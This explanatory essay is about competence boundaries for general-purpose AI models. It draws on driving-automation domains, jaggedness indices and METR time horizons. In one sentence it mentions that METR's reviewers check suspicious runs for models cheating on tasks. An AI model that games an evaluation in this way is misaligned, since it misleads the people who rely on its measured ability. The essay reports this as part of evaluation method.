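# What a competence boundary means for a general-purpose AI model

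## What a competence boundary is, and how narrow systems get one

A competence boundary separates the situations a system handles reliably from those it does not. Engineers routinely write one down for a machine with a single job. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which developers train on broad data and people then use for many kinds of work that nobody separately built it to do. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. Such a model accepts almost any request, so it is not obvious what list of conditions its developer could publish.

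The competence boundary of an automated driving system is called its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard whose vocabulary California's regulators also use, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a maker has specifically designed the system or one of its features. These can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic, and road details such as lane markings. The standard gives the examples of a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, along one prescribed route. All the conditions must be met at once, so the truck is outside its ODD at night even if it is on the right road.

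Real ODDs vary greatly in how much they cover. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT only for highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, and excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads (California DMV, 2023). Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which covers the company's driverless taxis in California, is far broader. Within a mapped area, it includes every type of road from freeways to driveways, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the roadway, and it doesn't mention flooding.

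A car's behavior at the edge of its ODD depends on its level of automation under SAE International's scheme. At Level 3, the car does all the driving inside its ODD while a person stays ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready, and Level 5 has no ODD limits. Makers design Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their ODD limits and prevent operation outside them. When an ODD condition is no longer met, a Level 3 car alerts its user to take over, and a Level 4 car can bring itself to a stable stop.

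The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's deployment regulations, requires the maker of an ordinary driverless car to drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD before deployment. The maker must also list the common conditions in which the car cannot operate reliably, certify that the car is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside the ODD, and describe how it reacts if it ends up there anyway.

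The list of conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) is mostly a matter of human judgement. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), experts traditionally write the ODD early in development, and it remains an approximation of the real conditions. The range of a single parameter, such as speed, can be easy to state, but how parameters affect one another is often almost impossible to specify in advance, especially when weather is involved.

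### The competent region

An ODD is a list of conditions, whereas competence is a matter of how often a system succeeds. To define the second exactly, four things have to be fixed:

- a space of situations $X$;
- a set-up $c$, meaning everything around the system that affects its result (sensors, maps and remote staff for a car; prompt, tools, number of attempts, sampling and surrounding software for a language model);
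- a criterion of success;
- a success threshold $t$, the success rate a situation needs in order to count as inside.

The competent region is then

$$R = \{x \in X : P(\text{success} \mid x, c) \ge t\}$$

and the competence boundary is the edge of $R$. The probability has to absorb whatever $x$ leaves open. Part of that is randomness in the system itself. The rest is every detail that the description of the situation omits, and this part causes more trouble than one might expect.

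Suppose a town runs a driverless shuttle, with these (invented) success rates per trip:

| Situation | Cameras only: arrives unaided | Cameras and radar: arrives unaided | Cameras only: arrives unaided and on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Wet day | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| Dry night | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.970 |
| Wet night | 0.960 | 0.991 | 0.800 |

With only cameras, a threshold of 0.99, and success defined as arriving unaided, the region includes every situation except wet nights. Raising the threshold to 0.995 also excludes dry nights. Adding radar at the original threshold brings all four situations into the region. If success is instead defined as arriving on time, the region includes only dry days.

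Changing $X$ is subtler. Suppose the town describes situations only as "day" or "night". If half of all nights are wet, the night-time success rate is 0.976, so night falls outside the region. This excludes dry nights too, even though the shuttle can handle them. If only one night in twenty is wet, the same shuttle has a night-time success rate just over 0.990, so night is inside. A town with these drier nights can truthfully claim 99% reliability at night while sending the shuttle out on wet nights, when it fails one trip in twenty-five.

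Once those four choices are fixed, the region always exists, because every situation has some probability of success that either reaches the threshold or doesn't. The region may be empty, or so scattered that no description of it is shorter than a list of its members, but a general-purpose model cannot literally have no competence boundary. People who say it has none presumably mean that nobody can describe the boundary in a usable form, and evidence can settle that claim. Their worry has some basis, since these models show jaggedness, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs from the human one.

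### Three tests of a useful boundary

If existence comes free, usefulness has to be earned. A boundary is worth writing down to the extent that:

1. someone, or some device, can recognise it before the system runs;
2. success on tested cases inside it supports an inference to untested ones;
3. it stays roughly where it is when the set-up changes a little.

"The trips on which the car will succeed" is an accurate boundary, but it fails the first test because nobody can tell in advance which trips those are. ODDs rely heavily on the hour and the location because anyone can check them with a clock and a map. Weather is harder to check. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. The company suspended its Bay Area service that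 day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later it paused service again, ahead of storms that forecasters expected over Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). In the first storm, the limit became clear only when cars got stuck. The second pause relied on a forecast, which made the boundary easy to recognise in advance but crude, as such boundaries often are, because it cancelled many trips that would probably have gone fine.

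Some conditions also change too quickly for anyone to check them before departure. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of faded paint, the feature can keep driving by using a digital map or the car in front. If the lines stay obscured for longer, it requests that the user take over. For such conditions, checking "before the system runs" has to mean checking before the system continues onto the next stretch of road.

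The second test is how much 50,000 miles can show. Those miles are a sample, and they are good evidence about the next mile only if the listed conditions are the ones that determine success or failure. Waymo's ODD lists freeways but does not treat construction closures separately. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the DMV barred the company's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, after three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The department cited "recurring incursions" into such zones. (Waymo replied that the incidents there involved no injuries or collisions.) Successful freeway miles, however many, were weak evidence about closures, just as dry nights in the shuttle example are weak evidence about wet ones. The usual remedy is to narrow the domain. According to University of York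 guidance on assuring autonomous systems, developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions may need to add restrictions. The DRIVE PILOT permit already excluded construction zones.

A different remedy is to build the domain from data. Christensen and colleagues take recorded operating conditions as anchor points and score any new condition $x$ by its combined closeness to them, $\alpha(x)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is inside the ODD when $\alpha(x) \ge \zeta$, for a threshold $\zeta$ that they calibrate on held-out data. The resulting region resembles the competent region, but it is defined by a threshold on closeness instead of the threshold $t$ on success, so it can include familiar conditions in which the system does badly. The method makes the inference from known to new conditions explicit, but someone still has to show that the system tends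 to succeed in conditions close to the recorded ones.

The third test, stability, gets less attention in driving because one company controls the whole set-up, but it still comes up. Waymo applies a single ODD description to two vehicle platforms, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, which assumes that the boundary stays the same when the car changes. Regulators are more cautious about changes to the terms of operation. To amend the operating parameters on its permit, a maker of ordinary driverless cars must submit an updated safety case to the California DMV and complete at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD. With a language model, every user who rewrites a prompt or connects a tool changes $c$, and no comparable testing follows. If the boundary moved with each change, any measurement of it would be out of date before it was finished.

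### Scope, self-knowledge and refusal

An ODD is an assigned scope, meaning the work that a system's makers intend it to do or that a regulator permits, rather than a competence boundary. SAE International acknowledges that ODD limits generally reflect technical capability but may also reflect business considerations such as revenue potential. It also says that manufacturers assign its levels of automation to express design intent, and that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify them. A feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even when it meets a road it cannot handle. Makers hope that the assigned scope lies inside the competent region, and they test the system to gain some confidence that it does. But either can change without the other. On 11 November, for example, an order removed every freeway from Waymo's scope in California without changing how well its cars could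 drive on them.

Self-knowledge, the system's ability to tell which side of the boundary it is on, is a separate property. The SAE standard gives the example of a Level 4 car that meets unannounced roadworks well within its ODD. The car signals to a remote human that it cannot proceed, and the human supplies a path around the obstruction. The car was within its scope but beyond its unaided competence, and it detected this. The cars on Highway 101 were also within their scope when they reached a closure, but they drove in. The joint ISO and SAE edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, treats driving and fallback (the response to a failure, or to leaving the ODD) as distinct functions, and notes that a system able to perform one cannot necessarily perform the other.

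A model's refusals do not always match the limits of its competence. A chatbot may decline to write a phishing email that it could write very well, because its developer trained it to decline. It may also accept a task that it will do badly. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to measure what a model can do. Abstention is a broader term that covers declining, not acting, and handing the matter to someone else. It is useful for safety when it tracks the competence boundary, and whether it does has to be checked separately.

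One might want to give an AI system a simple safety rule: *ask for help when you are outside your competence*. The University of York guidance has an equivalent for vehicles. The vehicle operates safely within defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing control to a driver or stopping. The rule has no definite meaning until someone specifies which competence boundary it refers to. For example, the camera-only shuttle would call for help on wet nights if the threshold were 0.99, and on every night of the year if it were 0.995.

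The rule also needs a trigger. If the trigger is a written list, somebody must be able to describe the region. If it is the system's own estimate, the rule depends entirely on how well the system can judge its own competence. An overconfident system fails to request help when it most needs it, while an underconfident one requests help so often that the people responding may stop paying attention.

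Makers of automated driving systems can list the conditions a system is designed to work in, called its operational design domain (ODD), because they fix the set-up, people roughly agree on what a successful trip is, and a manageable number of measurable conditions describe the road. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) consider it "practically impossible" to construct an equivalent of the ODD for general-purpose models.

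The nearest thing in driving to a general-purpose system is Level 5. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an ISO standard for specifying ODDs, describes the Level 5 ODD as unlimited, but human ability still sets an implicit boundary. SAE International requires a Level 5 car to drive wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could, and accepts that flooded roads, glare ice or a white-out may stop the car as they would stop the driver. Human ability is an unreliable boundary for a general-purpose model because the model's abilities are jagged, so it may fail at a task that people find easy.

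## Uneven and context-dependent skill

Long before researchers used the word "jaggedness", they noticed that AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the idea to Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning took a machine relatively little computation compared with basic perception. They also cite GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could learn complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

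The word "jagged" comes from a working paper of September 2023, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors. They describe a competence boundary for AI, which they call a frontier, with some tasks well inside it and others outside, even though the tasks seem about equally hard. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence", which he said he had come up with, for models that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) concludes in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term.

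### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They measured each consultant's starting performance, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief overview of how to write prompts. One kind of task involved inventing a product and bringing it to market. The other was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile spreadsheet data with subtle clues in interview notes.

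On the product assignment, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Consultants whose initial performance was in the lower half improved by 31%, and those in the upper half improved by 11%.

On the strategy case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a critical point in the interviews, and its users tended to adopt its wrong conclusion.

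Two assignments are too few to map the frontier, and the experiment measured people working with a model rather than the model alone. But it is good evidence that experienced professionals with an incentive to get the answer right can cross the frontier without noticing. Both assignments resembled the consultants' ordinary work, so a label like "management consulting" would have covered both, and lessons in prompting did not help the consultants notice the difference. *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026, when GPT-4 was several generations old, so the results don't show where the frontier lies today.

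Later models were more capable, but their skills were still uneven. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk Toner gave in October 2025, describes models from 2024 that answered about half the questions in a PhD-level science test but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried handing its routine work to AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it expects of staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's general index of capability.

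An average of 65% could mean that a model can do about two-thirds of every job or all of about two jobs in three, which are very different for a manager. Scores for separate fields are more informative. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. But these scores compare models with one another, and measuring jaggedness in the strict sense requires comparing them with people.

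### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a single number for how jagged a model is. They first convert the model's score on each task to a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. For task $i$, they subtract the human average $\mu_i$ from the model's score $x_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how much people's scores vary.

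The next step is to clip extreme values. Any z-score above a limit $C$ becomes $C$, and any below $-C$ becomes $-C$:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C, \min\left(C, \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Without clipping, one task at which computers vastly outperform people would outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do might give an infinite score. Morris and colleagues give the example of $C = 3$, which is close to the 99.9th percentile of human performance.

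The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}'$ is their mean:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar{z}')^2}$$

It is 0 when the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it cannot exceed $C$. The worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests, a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

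| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | -1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in roughly the top 3% in mathematics and the bottom 16% in visual reasoning. Its mean z-score is 0.49, and both scores lie about 1.50 from that mean, so $J = 1.50$. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean is 1.38 and $J = 0.91$. It is better at both tasks, and its performance is more even because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics.

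Two tasks can show very little, and Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method. With $N = 2$, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. If Gemini 3 Pro had a z-score of -2 on a third task (an invented figure), its index would rise to 1.76. Whether it was still smoother than its predecessor would depend on the older model's score on the same task.

The example also mixes baselines, comparing the models with experts on mathematics and with people in general on the puzzles. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults instead, both mathematics scores would presumably reach the limit of 3, which would raise the indices to 2.01 and 1.26, though the trend would remain.

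If a model beats people by at least three standard deviations on every task in the list, clipping makes all its scores equal 3, so its index is 0 however uneven its skill is above that level.

Morris and colleagues compare models with people because many worries about safety and usability concern the differences between what humans and models can do. Humans are uneven too, so the baseline is an aggregate of many people, which is also uneven. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as this aggregate counts as smooth rather than jagged, even if it recognises faces easily and multiplies seven-digit numbers badly, as most people do.

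Jaggedness therefore depends on both the model and the population it is compared with. Switching the comparison from adults in general to experts, or from unaided people to people with search engines, can change a model's index without changing its competent region, the set of situations in which it succeeds often enough. A low index also does not show that a model is competent, since a model that is equally bad at everything scores 0. Smoothness puts the boundary in a familiar place, so people can use their own sense of difficulty to guess which side of it a task is on.

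### Kinds of work, near-identical requests and repeated tries

The index captures unevenness between kinds of work, such as mathematics and visual puzzles. A model can also answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the wording changes slightly, or answer the same request in the same set-up correctly on one try and wrongly on another. These three kinds of unevenness affect a competence boundary differently, though people loosely call all of them "jagged" or "unreliable".

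Two hypothetical models each have an average success rate of 90% over ten wordings of one question. Model A succeeds on 90% of tries with every wording. Model B always succeeds on nine of the wordings and always fails on the tenth. With a success threshold of 95%, none of the wordings is in model A's competent region, while nine are in model B's. If a user can recognise a right answer and asks again when the first answer is wrong, model A will give a right answer within two tries 99% of the time, provided the tries are independent. Model B will fail on the tenth wording however often the user repeats it, so the user can get a right answer only by rewording the question.

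Differences in skill between kinds of work are the easiest form of unevenness to manage, because a label can describe them. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, by Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), examines such differences within science. They gave 155 open-ended questions to 30 variants of 19 models and counted how many ideas each produced before it repeated itself or became incoherent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. A label as broad as "science" would hide these differences.

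Mathur and colleagues also found that stronger models varied more from question to question, listing many ideas for some and few for others. Part of this variation is mathematical, because a count of ideas cannot go below zero but has no upper limit, so a higher average leaves more room for spread. Some questions may also have more possible answers. The finding is still evidence against assuming that a better average means even improvement across questions.

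The classic evidence on near-identical requests comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems from a widely used mathematics test. All the models they tested did substantially worse on these variations than on the original problems, a result that Melanie Mitchell dates to 2025 in her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*. In an example from the essay, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, of which five are a bit smaller than average. The size of those five kiwis doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

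Wording alone can have a similar effect. Mollick reported in an April 2025 post, reproduced by the blogger lennxa in *On Jagged AGI*, that his team's tests of prompting techniques had found dramatic changes in scores from differences in phrasing. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, writes that small changes in context length and formatting can also flip a result, but uses this as the starting point for a mathematical model rather than measuring it. This work establishes that the problem was real and widespread in earlier models, and that a benchmark score for a single wording cannot rule it out, but it does not show how sensitive the leading models of late 2026 are.

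Other parts of the set-up can matter more than wording. Mathur and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. It averaged around 18 ideas per question without extended thinking and between 31 and 35 with it. The variant that used the most reasoning did best, although it did not have the largest reasoning allowance. However, the paper cites earlier work in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. Results also vary between users, since some prompt badly. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the profile that benchmarks give with the one that users experience.

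Whether rewording a request moves a boundary depends on how one defines a situation. If a situation is a task, such as "work out how many kiwis Oliver has", the wording is part of the set-up, and each rewording may move the boundary. If every wording is a separate situation, the boundary stays fixed but separates sentences that mean the same thing. Either way, success on tested requests is weak evidence about untested ones that look almost identical.

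Repeated tries vary for a simpler reason. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it commonly draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference can change the rest of the answer. The definition of the competent region allows for this variation because it is based on a success *rate*, so a single success, such as an impressive screenshot, is not enough to place a request inside the boundary.

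### Why skill is uneven

The causes of uneven skill determine what a description of the competence boundary would have to mention. The most familiar explanation is gaps in training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, and trained a small language model from scratch to imitate the solutions.

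The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000, it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played. Bhatia next gave it a board one move away from the solution. It made a few moves, then lost the game by trying an impossible one. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities of over 97%. Bhatia's program always plays the most probable move, so running it again would produce the same failure.

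This is because random boards are rarely easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million random boards probably includes none. The model was trained only on boards that people find hard. Its average success rate was excellent because the test boards came from the same source as the training boards, but its competence did not extend to the easiest boards, where no human player would think to look for a gap.

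In this toy case, the obvious fix is to add easy boards to the training data. The fix is much less obvious for a general-purpose model, because its developers cannot list everything its training data lacks. Missing data may also not be the only problem. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quoted in the Yale Review, thinks these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, they would need denser coverage than a person does to reach the same reliability.

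Toner puts more weight on what developers can check automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so progress is fast in areas such as mathematics and code, where a computer can tell good solutions from bad ones. This helps much less with business strategy, where results may take years to judge, or with planning children's summer camps, which is not very taxing intellectually but involves friends, dates, reviews and several kinds of camp. If Toner is right, people can predict where part of the boundary lies, but not very exactly. Mathematics and software engineering are both easy to check, yet Lee's figures show GPT-6 Astra setting a record in one while trailing a rival in the other.

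Toner's talk lists further sources of unevenness that lie partly in the work itself. A programmer can paste a code base into a model as text, whereas a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown University has to use awkward web portals, work with outdated guidance and know whom to phone. In some settings, people are trying to make the system fail. Some work is physical, including parts of jobs that sound purely intellectual, such as running a chemistry laboratory. Toner expects AI to improve at many of these things but at different speeds, so unevenness may persist even as every ability improves. The opposing view is that AI will eventually automate AI research and use it to fill in its own gaps, and Toner allows that this may be right.

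Errors in the steps between a question and its answer may help explain why a model fails on one input and succeeds on a similar one, which missing data and missing rewards do not explain. For example, someone calculating a restaurant tip has to add up the bill first, and if their addition is slightly off, they will get most tips right and a few wrong. In a large model, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires or whether the model computes them. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, therefore built a game in which all these quantities are known.

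Each round of the game shows a board of four records, and each record places one of six fixed weights in one of five slots. The lower layer of the game is adding up the weights in each slot. The upper layer is predicting the next board from the total in slot 1 and a hidden switch. A slot-1 total of 12 units or less turns the switch off, a total of 24 or more turns it on, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board's slot-1 total is low with probability 1/2 and high with probability 1/4. When it is on, the total is low with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/2.

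Tsiokos trained small networks on the prediction only, from three random initialisations, without giving them the totals. He then fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to read the totals from the networks' internal states. The probes read the slot-1 total correctly on 97% to 98% of new boards, compared with 26% to 37% before the networks were trained. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, accuracy fell to between 5% and 10%. The networks had learned the part of the addition that the prediction required.

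The average prediction error was at most 0.0003 bits, well below the pass mark of 0.01. Yet on histories that Tsiokos constructed as a test, the worst error in the predicted probabilities was about 0.25, as large as if the switch were the wrong way round. In a later run he checked all 24,435 possible sets of totals. The three networks got 58, 328 and 87 of them wrong. At least 88% of each network's failures had slot-1 totals within one unit of 12 or 24, although fewer than 4% of all sets fall in those bands. Most of the failures therefore have a simple description in terms of the intermediate total, though they would look scattered and strange to someone who saw only the inputs and outputs.

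Learning the totals was not enough to remove the errors. Some networks were also trained to report the totals, but their predictions did not use those reports. When Tsiokos fed the reports into the prediction, misreadings fell from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. The format of the totals also mattered. Networks that received the exact totals as separate on-off signals, one for each possible value, misread 0, 0 and 2 boards, while those that received them as numbers misread 317, 121 and 10. This may be relevant to language models, whose results can also change when the same information is presented in a different format.

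Further training could also do damage. Tsiokos took a component that computed the totals perfectly and trained it for one step on the prediction alone. Afterwards it was right on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases. Smaller steps did far less damage, and blocking the prediction's influence on the component prevented the damage entirely.

The networks in each of these comparisons saw identical training data, so missing data cannot be the only cause of jaggedness. It is unknown how far this result extends. The networks had about 40,000 parameters and played a single game, and Tsiokos leaves larger systems as "a test to run". Some failures also remained even when the networks received perfect totals. If larger systems behave the same way, parts of their competence boundaries will depend on internal quantities that users cannot see, and a list of topics or job titles would miss those parts.

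### Gaps in the newest models

Mollick's descriptions show how the gaps have changed. In April 2025, he called the models o3 and Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because he found them superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He thought important gaps remained, but that they were no longer about "simple errors or hallucinations" and were therefore harder to describe.

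In Mollick's clearest example, he asked the model to build a website that recreated a notoriously hard literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The model covered all 35 major works on the syllabus and annotated poems with Auden's published remarks, and Mollick's checks found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and after he complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered that didn't take into account what Auden had said about it. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

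The model did better than one might expect on business strategy, which was Toner's example of work that is hard to check. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked it for a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and developed a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, based on the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before launch, so nobody knows whether the business would have made money. The work is still hard to check, as Toner said, because an expert can judge a plan in an afternoon but testing it would take a year of trading.

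This is one person's experience with tasks he chose himself. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat it. Bhatia wrote less than two months earlier that AI models "can still make basic blunders", and Epoch's tests do not suggest that office work has become easy for them. Models probably still make simple errors, but less often than before.

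Still, the change Mollick describes means that a competence boundary can depend on how success is judged. Anyone can verify that 9.9 is bigger than 9.11, so there is no dispute about the right answer. With the Auden site, Mollick was unsure whether the dull first version showed a weakness in the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted. The same website counts as a success or a failure depending on which explanation is right, and so the location of the boundary does too.

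## Boundaries drawn around tasks

Most of the evidence so far concerns jobs that someone might give a model, such as designing a website or analysing a brand, so it is natural to describe a model's competence as a list of the jobs it does well. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes short statements of the tasks each occupation involves. In principle, someone could mark every O*NET task on which a model reaches a chosen success threshold. The competence boundary would then run between the marked and unmarked tasks.

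Epoch AI, inspired by O*NET, made a smaller list of this kind for AI research. It divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses the list to sort the output of the company's coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps.

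Both lists divide work where human jobs divide. A model's success rate need not change at the same places.

### What counts as one task

An O*NET entry names a recurring duty, but testing a model requires single assignments with instructions and a way to score the result. The most carefully worked-out definition comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each take one. Debugging a complex system for many hours can be a single long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

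This definition is meant to capture difficulty, but a user may care about something else, such as getting every answer right. A model that solves each of 1,000 problems 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts ($0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$). For someone who needs a flawless set, the job is far outside the boundary even though each problem is well inside it.

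### Human time as difficulty

METR orders tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time and uses an estimate. The people it hires are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

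The model then attempts each task, six times under METR's current procedure, inside software that gives it tools and manages the exchange. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of $t$ multiplies the odds of failure by $e^\beta$, so a larger slope $\beta$ means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, $\beta$ averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which the same curve gives a success probability of 0.8.

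METR's first estimates for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the LessWrong user tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two points imply a slope of about 0.56, which gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
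| 8 hours | 26% |

The horizon is a measure of difficulty, though people often take it to be how long a model can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Why the horizon is not a safe limit

A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at shorter tasks. The table shows that GPT-5 would fail about a third of one-hour tasks. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of the same length, which the averages don't show. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

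A 50% horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance of succeeding at each task near it. Whether the success threshold is 50% or 90%, the tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeded appear to be inside its competent region and those on which it always failed appear to be outside, so changing the threshold affects only the tasks with mixed results. These groups can't be distinguished by how long the tasks take people, because the times are all about the same. Somebody about to delegate a two-hour job would need to know which group it belongs to, and the horizon doesn't show this.

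Each task was run six times. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a task will succeed on all six runs about 53% of the time, so some tasks that seem safe because the model succeeded every time may not be very safe.

In a later METR note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors warns that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly if errors are damaging and hard to spot. The 80% horizon may not be a safer guide because, as the author explains, it is not really a separate measurement. Both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two parameters. If a model starts succeeding at a few very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can get shorter even though the model has got no worse at short tasks.

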